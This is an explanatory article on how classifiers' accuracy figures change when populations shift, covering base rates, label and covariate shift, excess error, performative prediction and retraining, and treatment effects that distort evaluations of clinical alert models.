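# Classifiers and changing populations: telling model error from population change

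## How a classifier's accuracy figures depend on who is being classified

A classifier is a rule, today usually a trained statistical model, that sorts cases into classes. For example, it might label a tumour malignant or benign, a loan applicant likely or unlikely to default, or an essay human-written or machine-written. Before deployment, developers validate the classifier on cases whose true class they know and report the results as a few percentages. Those percentages depend on both the model and the population tested, so they can change if the population changes, even if the model stays the same.

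A population can change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as an epidemic, a new law or a war. It can also change because the classifier is used, as when doctors treat the patients it flags or applicants learn which answers get them a loan. When the accuracy figures then worsen, whoever runs the system has to work out whether the model is faulty and needs repair or the population has changed. A sound model may not need repair if its figures worsened because it faces harder cases.

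### The confusion table and its measures

Most of the common measures are calculated from the confusion table, which counts cases by predicted class and true class. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives one for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. If doctors treat a probability of 10% or more as a positive result, ADNEX flags 578 women, 414 with cancer (true positives) and 164 without (false positives). Of the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 had cancer (false negatives).

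Sensitivity is the share of true cases the classifier flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all cases classified correctly, here 79%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among people grouped by their true class, which nobody knows at the moment of prediction. Precision is calculated among those flagged, so a flagged patient needs that figure.

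Two further measures assess the probabilities behind the flags. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; ADNEX reached 0.91. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases rated at 20% should turn out positive. ADNEX did less well on calibration, since 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but put every woman below the 10% threshold.

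### What the base rate does to the figures

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the population that truly belongs to the class of interest. Bayes' theorem ties precision to it:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and apply it to 1,000 people from each of two populations.

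| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 18 |
| False negatives | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | 45 | 49 |
| True negatives | 855 | 931 |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

With the same model and threshold, precision drops from 67% to 27% because there are only a fifth as many true cases, while the non-cases, who produce the false alarms, are slightly more numerous. Accuracy rises slightly. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows that accuracy therefore rises as the base rate falls whenever specificity is higher than sensitivity. A rule that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate in the population with the 2% base rate.

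Calibration also suffers when the base rate changes. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a case a 50% probability of being positive where the base rate is 10%. Where the base rate is 2%, and positives and negatives otherwise look the same, the correct probability for that case is about 16%, because its odds fall in the same proportion as the base-rate odds (from 10/90 to 2/98).

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effects of changing class proportions on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then drew test sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew as the class proportions moved away from those of the balanced set used in development. AUC stayed reliable throughout, but for models without recalibration, accuracy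 differed from its development figure by as much as 0.18, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and true classes) by as much as 0.32.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, provided that the distribution of inputs within each class does not change. The classifier's output depends on the true class only through the inputs, so the distribution of outputs within each class does not change either.

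Real populations often break the condition. Medical researchers call the result the spectrum effect, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a simulation. In the simulation, people have a disease if a continuous trait, such as blood glucose, is above a cut-off, and a test measures the trait with error. The test mostly misclassifies people near the cut-off. If the trait falls across the whole population, the disease becomes rarer, but the remaining patients are also closer to the cut-off, so sensitivity falls while specificity rises. In their hypothetical example, a doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, figures from a comparison of clinic patients with clearly uninfected controls. If the doctor corrects only for the general population's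 base rate of 10%, the expected precision is 78%. But in that population the test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so its precision is actually 50%.

AUC depends on the mix of cases in a similar way. When patients resemble one another, their scores are closer together, which makes them harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of several ovarian cancer models across 17 centres. The AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

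### Kinds of population change

The population is a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the inputs a classifier sees and y is the true outcome. A population change is any change in that distribution after validation. Statisticians factor the distribution as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and name the common kinds of change after the factor that changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, p(x), while p(y | x) stays the same. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the case of a car detector that learned from sunny scenes and then meets snow; what counts as a car is the same.
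- Label shift is a change in the base rate, p(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. During a pneumonia outbreak more people are ill, but the chest X-rays of the ill look as they always did.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcomes. A patient becomes resistant to a drug, and the same dose no longer has the same effect.

These kinds of change overlap. Label shift usually alters p(y | x) too. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence in an epidemic. Under one convention, found in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), "concept shift" therefore refers only to changes in p(y | x) that leave p(x) alone. Actual populations rarely change in only one of these ways. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that neither covariate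 shift nor label shift alone is enough for common tasks, and analyses changes that combine them.

A mixture of this sort affected EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. According to the 2023 review by Van Calster and colleagues, patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients with the same risk factors seem to have become more likely to survive, plausibly because surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only the AUC would have missed that the model increasingly overestimated risk.

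A change in the population is exogenous if it would have happened without the model, and endogenous if the deployed model caused it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give hospital examples of both. The ageing of the population is exogenous. A triage system that alters which patients turn up causes an endogenous covariate shift. If a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted and staff prevent the readmission with follow-up care, the link between the patient's features and the outcome changes, which is an endogenous concept shift. (Barboza and colleagues instead use the two words for a variable's position in a causal graph.) Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, represent endogenous change with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

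The worry that predictions can change the outcomes they predict is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for the opposite case, in which a false belief makes itself true. For example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is insolvent rush to withdraw their money and so ruin it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces.

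In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary control, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to steer behaviour. Another economist, Robert Lucas, argued in the same decade that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

### Excess error and model error

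An accuracy figure that has worsened since validation can have three explanations. The model may have been wrong from the start, and validation missed it because the cases were too few or unsuitable. A change in the population may have made a correct model wrong. Or the figure may have worsened even though the model still predicts as well as its inputs allow.

Telling model error from population change requires a benchmark. Let R(P) be a model's average loss on a population P, where loss is the penalty chosen for each error, and let R\*(P) be the average loss of the best possible model that uses the same inputs. R\* is seldom zero, because people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. The excess error is the difference, E(P) = R(P) − R\*(P). *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) divides excess error into a part that arises because the chosen family of models is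 too limited and a part that arises because training did not find the best model in that family.

Now let P₀ be the population at validation and P₁ the population later on. The later loss has three parts:

R(P₁) = R\*(P₁) + E(P₀) + [E(P₁) − E(P₀)]

E(P₀) is the model error, the excess that would exist even if the population had not changed. The bracketed term is the excess added by population change, and it can be negative if the model suits the new population better. R\*(P₁) is the difficulty of the cases themselves. If only that term has risen, no other model with the same inputs would have avoided the loss of accuracy.

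The classifier from the table shows how much these quantities can differ from the headline figures. Suppose its flag is the only input available and all errors are equally serious. At a base rate of 10%, following the flag produces 55 errors per 1,000 people and no other use of the flag does better, so the excess error is zero. At 2%, following the flag produces 51 errors, but calling everyone negative would produce only 20. The excess error rises to 3.1 percentage points even though accuracy improves. Now suppose a missed case is nine times as serious as a false alarm, the ratio implied by the 10% threshold for ADNEX. At a base rate of 2%, following the flag then gives a weighted error total of 67 per 1,000 people, against 180 for calling everyone negative and 980 for calling everyone positive. With this weighting, following the flag is the best option at both base rates, so the excess error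 stays at zero. Precision still falls from 67% to 27%, and whether that is a fault depends on how serious each kind of error is.

A model's AUC can fall when the model is still correct and hold steady when it is not, as Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) found by simulation in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. They fitted a model with one predictor and an AUC of 0.92, then applied it to a population with less varied patients and an unchanged relation between predictor and outcome. The AUC fell to 0.88. A model refitted on the new population also scored 0.88, so the fall came from the change in patients and not from an error in the model. In another run, the patients were more varied and the predictor's true coefficient had dropped from 3 to 2. The AUC stayed at 0.92, but it would have risen to 0.96 if the coefficient had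 still been 3. Refitting could not raise the AUC, because a model with a single predictor ranks patients in the same order with either coefficient. The predicted probabilities were wrong, however. For a patient one unit above the mean, a model with the old coefficient gives a risk of 95% when the true risk is 88%.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, make the corresponding point about decisions, using the example of a boundary between two police districts. The old boundary remains the best one available if demand grows evenly everywhere, but not if demand moves from one neighbourhood to another. They argue that a monitor should test the gap between the current decision and the best one, since loss can rise without any such gap.

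The gap is hard to measure because nobody observes R\* directly. A refitted model can stand in for it, but refitting requires cases from the new population with trustworthy outcomes. Other methods, such as the one in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), split a change in loss between shifts in the mix of cases and shifts in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Real declines tend to involve both. Across 104 models of cardiovascular risk, the median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 on new patients. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it only to 0.68, so the greater similarity among new patients explained about a third of the fall.

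## Performative prediction: models that change the data they are judged on

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the population they make predictions about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the field. One of its examples is a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it judges likely to default, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

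### Performative risk, stability and optimality

The framework starts from the distribution map, D(θ), introduced in the previous section. Ordinary supervised learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on one fixed population. Once models influence their populations, each candidate has to face a population of its own. The measure of a model is then its performative risk, the expected loss on the population that its own deployment produces:

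PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case, meaning its inputs and outcome together, and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the population. To separate the two roles, Perdomo and colleagues define the decoupled performative risk:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The first argument is the deployed model, which shapes the population, and the second is the model under evaluation. Some later papers, such as *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), put the two arguments in the opposite order. In either order, the performative risk is the special case where both arguments are the same model.

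A model is performatively stable if, on the population it produces, no other model in its family has a lower loss, so retraining on data from that population gives the same model back. A model's performative risk is its loss on the population it produces, and a model is performatively optimal if no other model in the family has a lower performative risk. Many uses of the framework concern people who adapt to be classified differently, a special case called strategic classification, but the definitions do not depend on why the population changes.

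### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each case has a single input X, either +1 or −1, and an outcome Y, either 1 or 0. The model predicts that Y will be 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the strength of the link between X and Y without a model, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. When ε is positive, predictions are partly self-fulfilling.

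In this example, μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. Before deployment, Y is 1 in 70% of the cases with X = +1 and in 30% of the cases with X = −1. Supervised learning finds these probabilities exactly, with θ = 0.2. The model's squared loss is 0.2100, all due to the randomness in Y, so its excess error is zero.

Deployment then moves the true probabilities to 72% and 28%, but the model still predicts 70% and 30%, so it is now miscalibrated. Even so, its squared loss falls to 0.2020, and its accuracy, counting any prediction above 50% as a 1, rises from 70% to 72%. A model that predicted 72% and 28% would now have a loss of 0.2016, so the excess error has risen from 0 to 0.0004.

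Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, give the decomposition that explains this. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability p, the expected squared loss of a prediction q is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the prediction's error, and the second is the outcome's uncertainty, which is greatest at p = 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The coin's loss is 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.2100 before deployment and 0.0004 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2020 afterwards. The model's influence has made the outcomes more predictable, which lowers the second term by 0.0084, so the total loss falls even though the prediction now has an error of 0.0004.

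With a self-defeating influence of the same size, ε = −0.1, the true probability for X = +1 falls to 68%. The loss rises to 0.2180 and the accuracy drops to 68%, but the excess error is again 0.0004. Loss and accuracy therefore both improve in the self-fulfilling case and both worsen in the self-defeating case, although the model's predictions are off by two percentage points in each.

The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the three models compare as follows.

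| | Supervised | Stable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| Prediction for X = +1 | 70.0% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| True probability after deployment | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| Loss on the original population | 0.2100 | 0.2105 | 0.2125 |
| Loss after deployment (performative risk) | 0.2020 | 0.2006 | 0.2000 |
| Excess error after deployment | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0006 |

The stable model is the only one whose predictions match the outcomes that follow. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme. It predicts 75% where the true probability is 72.5%, which gives it the largest excess error, but these predictions also push outcomes towards certainty, which gives it the lowest loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low performative risk: learning, which means fitting the current population well, and steering, which means moving the population to where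 prediction is easier. The optimal model has the highest loss of the three on the original population, but steering makes up for this by lowering its loss by 0.0125, compared with 0.0080 for the supervised model.

The stronger the positive feedback, the more an exaggerated forecast can lower a model's loss. Tsoy and colleagues analyse a linear response model, in which a treatment might, for example, help 60% of patients if nobody made a forecast, while a placebo effect moves the actual success rate to midway between 60% and the forecast. A forecast of 60% comes true and has a squared loss of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the success rate to 80% and has a loss of 0.20, the lowest possible, despite being wrong by 20 percentage points. With negative feedback, the optimal forecast is closer to 50% than the actual rate is.

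### When retraining settles down

The usual remedy for a changed population is to retrain on fresh data, but if the model influences the population, deploying the retrained model changes the population again. Perdomo and colleagues call this retraining repeated risk minimization when each round finds the best model for the population that the previous model produced. For the coin, each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.1θ. The supervised model has θ = 0.2, and the next rounds give 0.22, 0.222 and so on. The distance to the stable value of 0.2222… shrinks tenfold every round.

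Their main theorem gives three conditions under which retraining always behaves like this.

- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with constant γ. It curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so each population has one best model, and the slope of the loss grows by at least γ per unit of distance from it.
- The loss is jointly smooth, with constant β. Its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
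- The distribution map is ε-sensitive: two models whose parameters are a distance r apart produce populations at most εr apart. The distance between populations is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases have to move to turn one population into the other.

If ε is below γ/β, exactly one stable model exists, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

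The proof compares two models, each deployed and then retrained. Suppose their parameters are a distance r apart. Sensitivity means the populations they produce are at most εr apart. Smoothness then means the slope of the average loss at any parameter value differs between the two populations by at most βεr. The best model for the first population has zero slope on that population, so its slope on the second is at most βεr. Strong convexity means it must therefore lie within βεr/γ of the best model for the second population. These two best models are the retrained models, so retraining multiplies the distance between the original pair by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is less than one, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

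### When a condition fails

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when the model influences the data only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. A positive θ produces a positive y, for which the best model is θ = −1. That model produces a negative y, for which the best model is θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth, or if ε reaches γ/β.

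If the distribution map has jumps, there may be no stable model. In another example from the paper, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes θ alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Each retrained model fits its training data perfectly, then has a loss of 1, the worst possible, on the population it produces. The optimal model, θ = ½, has a loss of 0.25.

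Such jumps occur in practice when an institution acts on every prediction beyond a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, and cites evidence from Wisconsin that actual graduation rates jump at the threshold. A map with such a jump has no finite ε, so the original theorem does not apply.

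Finding a stable model is hard in general, even with methods other than retraining. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1. It is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which they think an efficient algorithm is unlikely. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a population that shifts linearly with the parameters. They also prove, without assuming anything about computational hardness, that every method that learns about the problem only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. A stronger penalty on large parameters (regularisation) can raise γ enough to bring εβ/γ below 1, but it also changes which models are stable and can remove the useful ones.

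Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by randomising over several models instead of using one. They use no-regret algorithms, which update the model after each new case and whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that if an institution picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves as the algorithm runs. They assume nothing about how the population responds. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, one stable mixture uses θ = ½ half of the time and a value just below ½ the other half. Half of the outcomes are then 1, and no single prediction does noticeably better than ½. Retraining on all the data gathered so far, rather than only the latest batch, also leads to predictions near ½, because the average of the alternating outcomes approaches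 ½.

### A simulation with credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a dataset of 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. The experiment was semi-synthetic, with real borrowers but responses specified by the researchers. A logistic regression predicted default from ten features, three of which borrowers could change: their use of existing credit lines and their numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans. After each deployment, every borrower shifted each of these three features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. The borrowers' default outcomes stayed the same.

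Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. In a version with only two features, few enough to plot, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, while a large ε made retraining oscillate.

Retraining also converged in the simulation at some values of ε beyond the range the theorem covers. In this simulation, γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so the theorem applies only when ε is below roughly 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 qualified. A variant that takes a single gradient step per round also converged for small values of ε, although none of them met the corresponding condition. The threshold is exact in that retraining fails on some problems just beyond it, but an institution beyond the threshold cannot conclude that its own retraining will fail. Because every simulated borrower followed the same formula, the experiment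 is evidence of how retraining behaves under a given response, not of how borrowers actually respond.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

An institution can check a deployed model's stability with ordinary data, by training a new model on cases collected after deployment. If the new model does no better on that population, the deployed model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, because the data it generates cannot provide evidence against it.

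The check does not measure the losses that other models would have on the populations they would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability concerns a single population, while proving optimality requires comparing every model on its own population and therefore knowing the whole distribution map. The check also compares a model only with others in the same family, so a stable model can still have excess error if the family is too limited.

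Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. A stable model should therefore be nearly optimal when ε is small, unless L is so large that the bound is useless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example of this, in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

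In their example, the data consist of a single value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. The performative risk is therefore (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Set β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −10 to 10. The loss can be negative, so it is easiest to follow its negative, the profit. Deploying θ = 10 gives a profit of 25. Retraining on the resulting data gives θ = 7.5, which would have a profit of 28.1 if the data stayed the same. But deploying this model changes the data, and the profit is only 14.1. The next round gives θ = 5.6 and a profit of 7.9. Retraining converges to the stable model, θ = 0, where the profit is zero. The highest possible profit is 25, at θ = −10 and θ = 10.

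The conditions of the retraining theorem all hold in this example, since ε is below γ/β = 1. Yet whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the worst model. Comparing the old and new models on the latest data makes each round look like an improvement, but the loss that matters appears only after the new model is deployed.

Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex if the population's sensitivity to the model is below γ/(2β) and its response to intermediate models meets a further condition. A developer can then find the optimum by deploying slightly different models and moving towards those with lower risk. For some kinds of response, they also propose a quicker method, which first estimates the distribution map from several deployments and then minimises the risk that the estimate implies.

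Low performative risk is not a sufficient standard either. The optimal coin model misstates the probabilities, and the optimal forecast for the treatment predicts success for every patient. The bank's model could be stable and accurate while its interest rates push applicants into default. Neither stability nor low performative risk reflects what happens to the people in the population unless the loss function includes it.

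### Populations with memory

The distribution map assumes that a population responds only to the model currently deployed. Real populations take time to learn about a new model, and some of their responses to the old one persist. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next population depends on both the new model and the current population:

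dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the population's response takes effect each round, and the rest of the distribution carries over from the round before. If δ = 0.25 in the coin example, deploying the supervised model raises the true probability for X = +1 from 70% to 70.5% in the first round, to 70.9% in the second, and then gradually toward 72%. An evaluation after one round would show a quarter of the eventual change.

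If the population depends weakly enough on its previous state, repeated use of the same model brings it to a fixed point. The counterpart of a stable model here is a stable pair, which consists of a population that no longer changes under the model and a model that is best for that population. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the population's sensitivity both to the model and to its own previous state. For a memoryless population the condition is εβ/γ < 1, which is easier to meet.

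They show with an example that the stricter condition is necessary. The outcome in each round is 1 + ε × (previous outcome + model's prediction), and the loss is squared error, for which β = γ. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so the gap between successive models is multiplied by 2ε each round. With ε = 0.4, the gap shrinks by a fifth per round and the model settles at 5. With ε = 0.6, the gap grows by a fifth per round and the model never settles, although it would settle in a memoryless population with the same ε.

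Groups can also differ in how quickly they respond to a new model. Brown and colleagues adapted the credit simulation to a population of three equal groups: the first responded to the current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds with ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. When the institution waited three rounds before each retraining, so that every group could catch up, the difference was 2.09%. With the wait, the model converged after fewer retrainings but took longer overall. The groups began as identical copies, so the whole difference came from how quickly they responded.

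Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that its population follows a fixed transition map, let alone measure the map's sensitivity. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements about when retraining is sensible. The same caution applies to much of the field because most published work is theoretical and rests on strict assumptions, as ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* notes.

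### When the population also changes by itself

Both the distribution map and the transition map attribute every change in the population to deployed models. Lee and Zrnic add exogenous change by treating the population at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

The first part responds to the deployed model. The second part, Pₜ, changes over time for reasons unrelated to the model, and αₜ is its share of the mixture. When αₜ = 0, the mixture reduces to the original framework, and when αₜ = 1, all change is exogenous.

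The exogenous part dampens the feedback, because only a share 1 − αₜ of the population responds to a new model. Retraining therefore tolerates a stronger response. The condition becomes

ε < γ / [(1 − α_min)β]

where α_min is the smallest exogenous share over the period. If at least half of the population is always unaffected by the model, for example, the permitted ε doubles.

The stable model, however, now moves as Pₜ changes. Lee and Zrnic measure this movement by the path length, the sum of the distances between successive stable models. If the stable parameter goes from 0.22 to 0.25 and back to 0.23, the path length is 0.05, although the net change is only 0.01. They compare the performative risk of the retrained model with that of the stable model in each round and add up the differences. The total is at most a constant times the sum of the path length and the initial distance between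 the retrained and stable models. It therefore stays bounded over any number of rounds if the stable model does not move, but losses accumulate if it keeps moving, because retraining is always one round behind.

Each step of the path depends on how fast Pₜ changes, weighted by its share of the population, and on how much that share fluctuates. A large exogenous share can therefore help or hurt. Lee and Zrnic illustrate this with a second credit simulation, based on a dataset of 30,000 people. When they redrew the average features of the exogenous part at random every round, retraining did better the faster the exogenous share declined. When they kept the exogenous part fixed, the order reversed, and retraining did best with a population that did not respond to the model at all.

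Lee and Zrnic take αₜ as given. Someone who observes a single population after deployment cannot work out αₜ, because any value fits. If D(θ) and Pₜ both equal the observed population Q, their mixture equals Q whatever the share. Earlier data do not determine αₜ either. In the coin example, suppose the supervised model is in use and the true probability for X = +1 has risen from 70% to 72%. The model may have caused all of the change, half of it or none. These three explanations imply the same current data, the same loss of 0.2020 and the same excess error of 0.0004, but they imply different future outcomes, even if the exogenous part stays the same.

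| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the part that responds to the model | 72% | 72% | – |
| Probability in the exogenous part | – | 72% | 72% |
| Observed probability | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| After retraining, with a new prediction of 72% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 72% |
| After withdrawing the model | 70% | 71% | 72% |

Observing the population under a second model helps only if the exogenous part does not change between observations, and even then it may not reveal α. Suppose half of the population ignores the model and stays at 70%, while the other half responds with ε = 0.2. Every model then produces the same probabilities as it would if the whole population responded with ε = 0.1. Comparing models here can reveal only the product (1 − α)ε, the model's influence on the population as a whole.

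## When acting on a prediction prevents or hides the outcome

In hospitals, a model usually changes outcomes because staff act on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays high enough, and the records show an alert with no dangerous drop after it. Scoring the model against those records counts the alert as a false alarm, even if the patient would have deteriorated without treatment.

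The treatment is a confounding intervention, meaning an action that is prompted by a prediction and changes the outcome later used to score that prediction. The model appears less accurate when the treatment works better and when doctors respond to alerts more reliably.

### How large the distortion can be

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the distortion in two simulations. The first used a published model and real hospital records. Among patients whom the model flagged but doctors had not treated, the researchers relabelled a share as treated, then changed a share of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The model's scores stayed the same, but its AUC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24 as the two shares approached 100%. The ranking can become worse than chance because treatment prevents events among high-scoring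 patients, so most remaining events occur among low-scoring patients.

The second simulation had a million artificial patients and 100 clinicians, who differed in how much they relied on the alerts. Once the alerts had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and observed precision about 65% below, even though the model had not changed. A true sensitivity of 80% would then appear as 48%, and a true precision of 50% as about 18%. The simulated treatment was, on average, strong enough to cut a 90% risk to well under 1%, so weaker treatments should distort the figures less.

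### Correcting the figures

Suppose a model alerts doctors to 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without the model, 400 of those 1,000 patients and 100 of the other 9,000 would have had the event. The doctors respond to the alerts by giving more treatment, which prevents 200 events.

| | Without the model's influence | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Events among patients with an alert | 400 | 200 |
| Events among patients without an alert | 100 | 100 |
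| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who have no event. It stays the same because the alerts affect only the patients they flag.

The correction of Ansari and colleagues works back from the recorded column to the other one. Let P(D) be the recorded event rate, P₀(D) the rate that would have occurred without the model, and CE = P(D) − P₀(D) the model's causal effect on the rate. If the model has no influence on patients without an alert, their events are the same in both columns. Subtracting those events from P₀(D) leaves the events that patients with an alert would have had, which gives:

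corrected precision = recorded precision − CE / P(alert)

corrected sensitivity = 1 − P(event and no alert) / [P(D) − CE]

corrected specificity = P(no event and no alert) / [1 − P(D) + CE]

In the example, the recorded rate is 3% and the rate without the model would have been 5%, so CE is −0.02. Corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 40%, and corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80%.

The difficulty is that nobody observes P₀(D) after deployment. The event rate from before deployment can stand in for it only if nothing else has changed since. Ansari and colleagues instead calculate CE from the treatment:

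CE = (effect of treatment × share treated) after deployment − (effect of treatment × share treated) before deployment

Suppose doctors treated 400 of every 10,000 patients before deployment and 900 afterwards, and treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 40 percentage points. Then CE = −0.4 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.04 = −0.02.

### What the correction assumes

The correction requires knowing the treatment effect, and hospital records are a poor source for it. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients makes treatment look less effective than it is. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences between the two groups, but they cannot test whether unrecorded differences remain (unmeasured confounding). If they estimated the effect at 30 points instead of 40, the corrected precision would be 35% and the corrected sensitivity 78%.

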